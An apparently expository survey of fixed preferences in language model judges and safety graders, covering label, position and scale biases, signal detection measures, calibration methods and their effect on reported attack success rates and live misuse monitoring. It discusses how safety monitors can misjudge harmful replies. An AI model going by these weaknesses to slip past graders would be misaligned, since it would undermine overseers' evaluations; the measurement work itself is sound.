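# Correcting fixed preferences in language model judges and safety graders

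## What judges and safety graders do, and what a fixed preference is

A language model judge is a language model that scores, labels or ranks the output of another model. Judges have become common because human graders are slow and expensive. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), for example, used a small Llama model for the first pass of labeling more than 2.4 million replies. A safety grader is a judge that classifies a prompt or reply as safe, harmful or a refusal. It can be a guard model, which developers train specifically for this classification, or a general-purpose model with a grading prompt.

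Part of any such verdict can come from the judge rather than the text. A grader may return "safe" more readily than "unsafe", pick whichever of two replies comes first, or favour the longer one. A fixed preference is the part of the verdict that stays the same or follows a surface feature, whatever the content. "Preference" here means a statistical tendency in the outputs and implies nothing about wants. Researchers correct for it in three main ways: they measure what the judge returns when there is nothing to judge, show it the same replies in a different order, or adjust its verdicts with a statistical model or a set of human labels.

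The verdicts inform important decisions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that depend on safety evaluations: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and where to focus the next round of safety training. xAI (2026) uses a separate model to grade whether Grok 4.20 assisted with or refused requests that violate its policy. Graders also monitor live traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after replying.

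### From prompt to probability

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function of the items to evaluate and a context that holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. A pointwise judge gives a single item a score or a label, while a pairwise judge chooses the better of two items. A binary safety verdict is the simplest pointwise case, since there is one reply to judge and only two permitted labels.

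*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge by six components: the model checkpoint, the chat template, the rubric (the written grading criteria), the decoder that picks output tokens, the parser that reads them, and the serving software. Changing any of them produces a different judge, so the model's name alone does not identify one. A fixed preference measured under one rubric may be absent under another.

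Mechanically, the evaluator puts the rubric and the reply into a prompt that stops exactly where the verdict should begin. The model then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to the verdict, so the evaluator keeps only the permitted labels and renormalises. For a guard model with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the formula

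p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)],

where z is the logit of each label as the first output token. Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a probability of 0.73. The verdict is "unsafe" if this number reaches a threshold τ. At τ = 0.5 the more likely label wins. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), on a labelling system at LinkedIn, applies the same arithmetic to YES and NO and tunes τ on validation data, which changes the balance of errors without any retraining.

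Reading a verdict from first-token probabilities can go wrong in several ways. A label may have more than one spelling in the vocabulary, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. It also points out that a single sampled YES or NO keeps only one bit of information and loses most of the distribution's power to rank items. The problem is worse for numeric scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a check before scoring showed that the judge's first token was almost always a single digit, so a first-token reading would have turned a coherence score of 85 into an 8 with no error message. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, also note from earlier research that the first-token probability may not match the answer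 the model would go on to write.

### The verdict as a constant plus evidence

With two labels, the logarithm of the odds of "unsafe" is just the difference between the two logits. A simple model splits that difference for a reply x into three terms:

log-odds(x) = b + e(x) + noise.

Here b is a constant specific to the judge, and e(x) is the evidence in the content. Suppose b is −1.5. A reply with mildly incriminating content, e(x) = 1, then scores −0.5, which is a 0.38 probability of "unsafe", so it passes as safe. Without the constant, the probability would have been 0.73. The judge labels a flagrantly harmful reply with e(x) = 6 "unsafe" either way. A constant offset therefore changes the verdict on borderline items, which are often the ones an evaluation is meant to settle.

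Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use this structure for any number of answer options. They write the observed log-ratios as the sum of a prior shared across prompts, evidence specific to each prompt, and noise. To isolate the prior, they gave models random strings of letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. Random strings provide no evidence for one shift over another, but the models' answers clearly leaned towards some shifts, in a pattern that differed from model to model. They describe the prior as a compact summary of behaviour, which need not correspond to anything stored inside the model.

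A single constant can also combine several preferences. If a grader answers "no" too often to "Is this reply harmful?", it may be leaning towards the word "no", towards whichever option the prompt prints first, or towards judging replies harmless. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these by reversing the question, the printed order and the labels independently. For each matched pair of question forms, Huang models the two probabilities as σ((θ + m)/s) and σ((θ − m)/s). The logistic function σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the model's stance on the issue, m is the offset, and s sets how gradually the answers change with the stance. Only the offset changes sign between the two forms, so the difference between the two answers isolates the offset and their sum recovers the stance. Some recent models that passed an ordinary reversed-question check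 still leaned towards the affirmative verdict when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

Label and position preferences are both constant offsets in this sense. The label offset has the same size and direction for every item. The position offset also has a constant size, but its direction depends on which reply comes first, so swapping the replies can expose it.

The contribution of length or tone to a judge's score looks like w × f(x), where f(x) is a measurable surface feature of the reply and w is the weight the judge gives it. This contribution varies from item to item, so subtracting a single constant doesn't remove it. It is also hard to separate from real quality, since a longer answer is sometimes longer because it covers more. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had this problem in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* when they tested judges on answers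 rewritten in an emotional tone. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which a judge ought to notice.

Judges on commercial servers show some noise even at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most probable token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times on identical inputs and found that between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Averaging over reruns shrinks the noise term but does not change b. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise notes that a preference for the first position can still skew a majority vote.

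Confusing random variation with a fixed preference can reverse a comparison between judges. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary language model judges of 2026, which sometimes change a verdict when given the same prompt twice, with judges that return probabilities instead of text, which almost never do. The typical probability-returning judge kept a larger share of its verdicts when shown an irrelevant cue in eight of eleven tests. After the researchers subtracted the changes that repetition alone produces, it was more robust in only three.

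The additive model treats b as one number per judge, but b changes with the prompt. Weng and colleagues gave seven image-and-text models the same items under 15 rewordings of one safety question. The probability of "unsafe" for a given item varied with an average standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.30, enough to move many items across a threshold of 0.5. The offset is therefore a property of the whole configuration, including the prompt, and an estimate of it becomes outdated when anyone edits the rubric.

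### Discrimination and criterion

Evaluators often have only the verdicts, with no logits behind them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers detect faint stimuli, gives a way to separate skill from leaning using two error rates. Take "harmful" as the positive verdict. The hit rate H is the share of harmful items that the judge marks harmful, also known as the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless items that it marks harmful, and 1 − FA is the true-negative rate. Then

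d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Picture two bell curves of equal width along a scale of apparent harmfulness, one for harmless replies and one for harmful ones. The distance between their peaks is d′, the judge's discrimination. The criterion c says how far the judge's cut-off sits from the midpoint. A positive c means that the judge needs more evidence before it returns "harmful". The sign depends on which verdict counts as positive, and not everyone chooses alike: *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which computes both quantities for 14 judges, counts acceptance of a correct answer as the hit. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 make z infinite, and Gupta and Tanwisuth apply a small standard correction to the counts to avoid this.

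Suppose two judges have the same d′ of 2 and grade the same 1,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful. The strict judge has c = −0.5, which gives a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%. The lenient judge has c = +0.5, which gives rates of 69.1% and 6.7%. The strict judge flags 187 of the harmful replies and 247 of the harmless ones, so it reports a harm rate of 43%. The lenient judge flags 138 harmful replies and 53 harmless ones, so it reports 19%.

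The lenient figure is close to the true 20% only because two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The judge missed 62 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 53 harmless ones. The reported rate is always π × H + (1 − π) × FA, where π is the prevalence, the true share of harmful items in the set. If the prevalence changed much, the errors would no longer cancel.

| True share of harmful replies | Strict judge reports | Lenient judge reports |
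|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 56.7% |

Suppose these are replies to harmful requests, and the reported figure is the attack success rate, the share of such requests that a model complied with. One laboratory runs the strict judge on a model that complies 20% of the time and publishes a rate of 43%. Another runs the lenient judge on a model that complies 50% of the time and publishes 38%. The worse model appears safer, even though both judges are equally good at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

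Real cases look much like this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score whether replies showed an understanding of a danger, on 225 query-reply pairs. The judge passed 62.7% of replies with the pass mark at 3 and 56.9% with it at 4, while human annotators passed 66.2%. Accuracy can hide such a gap entirely. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies (the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates) of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called it, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples. Fixed preferences may often explain disagreement between safety graders too, though raw agreement figures cannot prove it. For example, in one harm category of *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku frequently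 labelled unsafe what the other judges labelled safe.

The criterion (c) is also easier to move than sensitivity (d′). Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the formulas to 13 models' own refusals of safe and unsafe requests, under eight families of system prompt. After allowing for the other factors, the prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variation in c and 8% of the variation in d′. These models were answering requests, not grading them, so applying the result to judges is an inference, but there is some weak evidence of a similar effect in judges. When Usami and colleagues gave one judge a stricter prompt, it stopped preferring one of two equally good answers, and its success at spotting a small real difference fell from 94% to 50%. They note that their data cannot show whether the judge's underlying ability to tell answers apart also changed.

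The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. If safety graders are similar, d′ and c calculated from a single pair of error rates are approximations, which can distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one but not much smaller differences.

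### When a lean towards "safe" is correct

Some offsets are correct. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an item is harmful equal the log-odds of harm before reading it plus the evidence from reading it. An ideal judge should therefore have a constant term of log[π/(1 − π)], where π is the proportion of items that are harmful. This term is zero only when half the items are harmful.

In ordinary use, far fewer than half of outputs are harmful. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the outputs of GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would. The ideal constant for that traffic is about −7.7. On a test set that is half harmful, the same constant would be a serious fault, because a reply whose content favours "harmful" by a thousand to one (a log-odds of 6.9) would still pass as safe. Test sets differ from traffic in this way, often on purpose. For GPT-5.6,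 OpenAI built its main evaluation from cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

The best threshold for flagging also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one output in 2,100 is harmful, a judge with d′ = 2 that maximised plain accuracy would flag almost nothing and catch only about two in every thousand harmful outputs, which is too few for a safety grader. Safety teams more often fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and see how much they catch. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another model's verdicts, any leaning in the stronger classifier affects the 78% figure. At the harassment prevalence above, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 21 false alarms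 for every harmful output in the traffic, whether or not that output was caught.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The literature uses "calibration" for two goals. Confidence calibration means that a judge's stated probabilities match its actual accuracy, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Null-input calibration and batch calibration are meant to correct the fixed preference instead. Null-input calibration divides the judge's label probabilities by those it gives to an input with nothing to judge, such as "N/A". Batch calibration divides them by their average over a batch of real, unlabelled items.

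A judge can be well calibrated and still have a fixed preference. Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, divides the log-odds by a positive number. This moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change and the offset remains. Platt scaling, which fits an added constant as well as a multiplier, can shift the offset, but it needs labelled examples. In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, a dummy classifier gave every item a 0.403 chance of being unsafe, the share of unsafe items in the training data. Its average calibration error was lower than the mean for 15 real prompts, even though it could not tell any item from any other. Lukassen and colleagues also found that better-calibrated judges were not less biased.

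When Weng and colleagues applied batch calibration to a single prompt, expected calibration error improved in only 5 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

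## Preferences for particular labels, numbers and answer words

### Reversing the scale

On a rubric that scores replies from 1 to 5, each number is only a label for a written description. If "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent" and the criteria stay the same, a judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent reply a 1 instead of a 5. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this.

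Seven judges scored every item three times at temperature zero, twice with the ordinary rubric and once with the reversed one. The researchers mapped the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale), so a reversed 1 counts as a 5. They then computed a deficit,

Δ = A_floor − A_flip,

where A_flip is the share of items whose ordinary score matches the mapped-back reversed score, and A_floor is the share that get the same score in both ordinary runs. The subtraction removes run-to-run noise, which was large here: A_floor ranged from 0.643 to 0.977, so in the worst case more than a third of the scores changed with no change to the prompt at all.

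The items came from five benchmarks: summaries (SummEval), replies with their own individual rubrics (BiGGen-Bench), chat replies on a ten-point scale (MT-Bench), pairs in which exactly one answer is correct (JudgeBench), and pairs that test human preference and safety (RewardBench). Even in the last two, the judge scored each reply alone. These are the deficits in percentage points:

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
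|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| gpt-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Kim and colleagues treat 2 points (0.02) as the smallest deficit of practical interest, and 30 of the 35 cells exceed it. In 25 of those, the 95% confidence interval also lies above zero. Deficits can be compared fairly only within a column, because exact agreement is harder to reach on a ten-point scale. Greater model size doesn't seem to reduce the deficit, since the larger Qwen model has the larger deficit on four of the five benchmarks.

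On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have similar raw agreement between the two directions, at 0.808 and 0.819. But Gemma reproduces its own ordinary scores 97.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% for gpt-5.4. Most of gpt-5.4's disagreement would therefore have occurred without a change in numbering direction, while that change causes most of Gemma's. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges on raw agreement but sixth on the deficit.

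A judge with a large deficit may still give sound scores on the ordinary rubric. A preference for particular digits would distort its scores under both the ordinary and reversed rubrics. But the judge might instead have learned from ordinary text that higher numbers are better, and that assumption would cause errors only when the rubric is reversed. Reversed rubrics may also be slightly harder to apply. On a subset of SummEval, gpt-4o-mini agreed with itself 90.2% of the time on the ordinary rubric and 86.6% on the reversed one. Allowing for this reduces its deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so lower consistency explains little of it. The experiment can't distinguish a digit preference from the learned assumption, and Kim and colleagues describe the deficit as excess sensitivity to reversal, without assigning a cause.

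The deficits also varied with what the judge was scoring. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source document, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the numbering affects scores less when the criteria are checkable. Safety doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was the second most affected capability on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are comparatively explicit.

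### What averaging the two directions removes

The proposed remedy is to score each item on both the original scale and a reversed one, convert the reversed score back, and average the two. Whether this works depends on how the preference varies across the scale.

Suppose a judge adds 0.4, on average, to whatever number it should return. A reply that deserves a 3 gets 3.4 on both the ordinary and the reversed scale, and the reversed score maps back to 2.6. The mean of the two scores is then 3, so the preference cancels exactly.

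Suppose the judge prefers the number 4. This pulls scores towards 4 in the ordinary run. It also pulls them towards 4 in the reversed run, where a 4 maps back to 2. Averaging the two runs turns the pull towards 4 into a pull towards 3.

Reversing the scale works worst for a judge that avoids both ends of it. On a five-point scale, such a judge gives an excellent reply a 4 in the ordinary order and a 2 in the reversed order, which maps back to 4. The two runs agree, so the test shows no deficit, and averaging them leaves the score at 4.

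In practice, averaging gave small gains over a single ordinary run. Agreement with human ratings improved in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by at most 0.04 in Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1). On the pairwise benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Averaging two runs can improve accuracy regardless of their direction, because it reduces noise and half-points break ties. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the mixed pair with two ordinary runs and with two reversed runs, for four judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 settings. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.84 points more accurate than two ordinary runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed runs, so most of that gain came from the reversed rubric rather than from mixing directions. Averaging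 the two directions spares an evaluator an arbitrary choice between them, but it takes two runs instead of one, and there is little evidence that it corrects scores better than repeating a single direction.

That choice of direction changes model rankings less often than it changes individual scores. Five of the seven judges ranked BiGGen-Bench's four systems identically in both directions, but for gpt-4o-mini the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.286.

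### Favourite scores and the ends of the scale

Replacing the digits altogether also changes scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) swapped the numbers 1 to 5 for letter grades or Roman numerals and kept the descriptions the same. Across five judges and four benchmarks, between 16% and 52% of scores changed. GPT-4o was among the steadiest judges, with 16% to 23% of its scores changing, mostly by a single point. These figures include ordinary disagreement between runs, so the effect of the labels themselves is smaller. Adding a reference answer marked as a 5 changed more scores, between 35% and 49%, but a reference answer also gives the judge real information.

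Such swaps show that the label affects the result, but not which scores a judge favours. One way to find those scores is to ask the model for random numbers and see which ones it produces too often. Another is to give it items whose correct scores are spread evenly over the scale.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, did the latter with a medical test in which patients draw a clock face. Clinicians score the drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet the full rubric and about 100 drawings at each level. All of the model families gave too many 1s and 4s. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that clinicians had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that they had scored 5. This bias doesn't show up in the usual summary figure, the share of scores within one point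 of the clinicians', which was 92% for GPT-5.

Some of this compression is unavoidable. An error on a drawing that deserves a 5 can only lower the score, so any imperfect rater will seem to avoid the ends of the scale. The researchers compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on the same kind of drawings. Errors towards the centre made up 25.6% of the image model's scores and 34.0% of GPT-5's, so roughly eight percentage points of GPT-5's compression need another explanation.

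Zhang, Elluri and colleagues attribute this to a scoring tendency rather than poor perception, because GPT-5 was able to award a 5. But it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5, which seems to be evidence of poor perception. A rater that could tell the two groups apart but simply gave few 5s would still give more of them to the better group. In signal detection terms, d′ for separating 5s from 4s is about −0.1, which is no discrimination. GPT-5 did better at the bottom of the scale, where it gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to 2% of those that deserved a 1. Here d′ is about 1.7, but the criterion for awarding a 0 is about 1.2, which is very strict. Loosening the criterion would therefore help with 0s but not with 5s.

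Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt, five for each level, reduced the problem. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, and it rose from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the 5s to 5%.

Safety grading is a very different task from scoring clock drawings, so harm scores may or may not show the same compression. If they do, an evaluation that counts an attack as successful only at the top score will underestimate the attack success rate, and reversing the scale will not reveal the problem.

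### Yes and no

Many safety graders answer with one word, and they can prefer a particular word regardless of the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other prompts turned the first option into a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?") or asked the model to agree or disagree with it.

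In English, the yes/no form made all five models reject the first option more often. GPT-4o rejected it 1,265 times out of 3,394 with the neutral prompt and 2,145 times with the yes/no prompt. Across the models, the increase ranged from 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

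The shift towards rejection is clear, but the published counts give less support to a general lean towards the word "no". The key evidence is the question "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to this question with the number of "Void" answers to the neutral prompt, which is the opposite verdict. A more direct check is to add the share of "no" answers to this question to the share for "Is this clause valid?". A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of the two, so the shares should sum to 100%. They sum to 107% for GPT-4o, which suggests a slight lean towards "no", and to between 71% and 83% for the other four models, which suggests a lean towards "yes". The neutral prompt is also a flawed baseline, because it always printed the same option first.

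In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested judges more directly. They asked 14 models both "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" about the same texts, and did the same for truthfulness, grammar and jailbreak detection (whether a reply gives usable help with a prohibited goal). A judge contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both forms, and every judge did so on some items. GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, contradicting itself on 5.7% of items on average, while two small Qwen and Llama models did so on about 60% or more. A model's average could hide a high contradiction rate on a single task. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar items but 70.9% of the toxicity items.

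The OpenAI models leaned slightly towards "no" and the Llama models slightly towards "yes", which matches the figures recalculated from Braun's counts. These leanings are much smaller than the contradiction rates. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, contradicted itself on about a fifth of items. If it had answered "yes" both times in every contradiction, its share of "yes" answers would have been about 10 points above an even split, but the reported lean is 2.2 points. Most of its contradictions therefore offset one another, so a fixed preference for one word cannot explain them. Hwang and colleagues did not measure how often a judge changes its answer when it gets the same question twice.

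Trouble with negation is another possible cause. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested ethical verdicts and found that open-source models endorsed an action about 29% of the time when the prompt said that someone should do it. When the prompt said that someone should *not* do it, the same models rejected the statement, in effect endorsing the action, 80% of the time. A model that partly ignores "not" will contradict itself on reversed questions even if it prefers neither answer word.

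For a safety evaluation, the size of the inconsistency matters more than its cause. Jailbreak detection was the least consistent of the four tasks on average, and even GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7% of the task's 300 items. Suppose that in all of these cases it answered "no" both when asked whether the reply gives usable help and when asked whether the reply avoids giving such help. Each item would count as a failed attack under the first question and a successful one under the second. The attack success rate would then differ by 10.7 percentage points between two questions with the same meaning.

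Changing the answer words can replace one preference with another. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system for checking whether model outputs comply with rules. The developers found that small models defaulted to "true" (compliant) even when they had detected violations. When the developers changed the options to A and B, the small models favoured A. The developers went back to "true" and "false", but told the judge to look for violations first and to reason in two steps before answering. They report that this removed the default to "true", but give no final figure.

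### When the policy departs from the judge's training

Besides favoring certain forms of answer, judges apply fixed standards of what is unsafe, and these can override the written policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 judges, including three guard models, in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Their main dataset had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had recorded the harm category and severity of each prompt, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy they wrote.

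The researchers' standard policy resembled those of the large AI companies. Deleting it from the judge's instructions made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the judges were already applying something similar. The researchers then wrote two altered policies. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a sensitive category was unsafe, even neutral information. A judge that followed either policy should have changed more than 15% of its verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

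A general failure to follow instructions does not explain this. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most judges correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of sports and non-sports texts. The exceptions included two of the guard models, Llama Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron safety guard. A harder test applied the same policy to the main dataset's prompts, many of them actually harmful, so the correct label was always "safe". Most judges also did well on this test, but the Claude models, Nemotron and a small Cohere model got more than 15% wrong. The preference is strongest in the models with the strongest safety training. In the additive model, it is part of the evidence term, so subtracting a constant would not remove it.

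Alloula and colleagues then replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "Category 1" and "Category 2" and removed all mention of safety from the instructions. Under the altered policies, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts on the same prompts as they had with the original labels, but still fewer than the policies required.

The labels were not necessarily the problem, because the new prompt also differed in other ways. The original asked the judge to decide how severe the content was and then apply a rule about severity. The new one stated, topic by topic, which content belonged in which category, and this may be easier to follow. More changes also did not always improve accuracy. Balanced accuracy under the altered policies rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%, but in another it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Arbitrary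 labels are worth trying when a policy is unusual, provided that the evaluator has human labels to check the result.

Judges differed consistently in how far they followed a new policy. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no reliable relationship with accuracy under the standard policy, so ordinary benchmark scores are little help in choosing a judge for a custom policy.

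### Whether the criterion moves alone

A better cut-off can repair a judge if its label preference only shifts the criterion, but not if the judge also discriminates poorly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives clear examples of both cases. Models had to decide whether a short German message came from a person or an AI. In pilot work, four commercial models all leaned heavily towards "human" and each labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages themselves.

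The confidence ratings behind the labels showed that the two models had different faults, although the labels alone would have suggested the same one. Laubrock summarised the ratings with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI message gets a higher "AI" rating than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC converts to a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the cut-off, d′ = √2 × z(AUC). Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.7 and 1.8. Its ratings contained useful information that was mostly lost in its labels, and a lower cut-off would recover much of it. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Moving the cut-off can't fix this because the order of the ratings is reversed.

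Laubrock's main experiments used six smaller open models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One experiment raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. An ideal judge would add ln 16, or about 2.77, to its log-odds of "AI" for every text. Most post-trained models shifted their log-odds by more than this, and the models without post-training shifted theirs by less. If safety graders behave similarly, telling one how common harmful replies are will shift its criterion in the right direction but probably too far.

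Post-training also reduced discrimination, by 0.34 in d′ on average. But it improved several models' performance on a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, from poor to good. Simple classifiers could read the correct answer from the models' internal activations almost perfectly both before and after post-training, so the models already had the information but had not been using it in their answers. Some contradictory answers to "toxic" and "non-toxic" questions may have a similar cause.

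A small amount of training can improve a model's judgments on some kinds of text and worsen them on others. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's authorship judgments improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became worse than chance on chat messages.

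## Estimating the preference from inputs with no content

When a judge discriminates well but favors one label, an evaluator can estimate the size of that preference and subtract it. Testing the judge on inputs with no content is a cheaper way to estimate it than collecting human labels. For example, if a grader puts 75% of its probability on "safe" when the reply is blank, the content of the reply can't explain that preference.

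### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced this idea under the name contextual calibration. They worked with GPT-3, which learned each task from a few labelled examples in the prompt. After one negative and one positive review as examples, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. For a safety grader, their procedure would run as follows:

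1. Keep the whole judging prompt, including the rubric and any examples, but replace the reply with a null input. Zhao and colleagues used three: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.
2. Read the probability of each permitted label for each null input, and average over the three.
3. For every real item, divide the probability of each label by that label's average from step 2.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

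Suppose the null inputs give "unsafe" an average probability of 0.25 and "safe" 0.75. A real reply gets 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for "safe", so it passes as safe. Dividing by the averages gives 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for "unsafe" and 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "unsafe" a probability of 1.6/2.4 = 0.67, which changes the verdict to "unsafe". The reply raised the probability of "unsafe" from 0.25 to 0.40, so its content was evidence of harm even though the uncorrected verdict was "safe".

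In log-odds, the correction is a subtraction. Subtracting the null input's score of −1.10 from the reply's score of −0.41 gives 0.69. With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the null input's probability. The judge still ranks the items in the same order, so the correction changes the criterion (c) but not discrimination (d′).

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as

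q = softmax(W p), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹,

where p holds the label probabilities for the item, p_cf holds the average for the content-free inputs, and W is a matrix with the reciprocals of p_cf on its diagonal. The softmax replaces the simple rescaling in step 4. It would give 0.69 instead of 0.67 in the example, with the same verdict.

Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The model had favoured labels that were common in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. On a topic task with 14 equally frequent labels, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". For one sentiment prompt, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, so almost all of the error came from a constant shift.

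But the correction also depended on the choice of null input. On film reviews, a smaller GPT-3 model had an accuracy of 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when calibrated with the single word "the", 79.4% with "the man.", and 79.0% with the standard set of three null inputs.

Under the additive model, a judge's log-odds are b + e(x) for a real item x and b + e(null) for a null input. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the offset b and leaves e(x) − e(null). The choice of null input matters because the correction is exact only if that input provides no evidence for either label. Later methods mostly differ in what they use as the reference.

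### Random words from the test set

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" is not neutral. On three sets of reviews, calibrating GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters) with "N/A" made its predictions lean towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A"s made them lean further. Calibrating with the same number of random English words did not have this effect.

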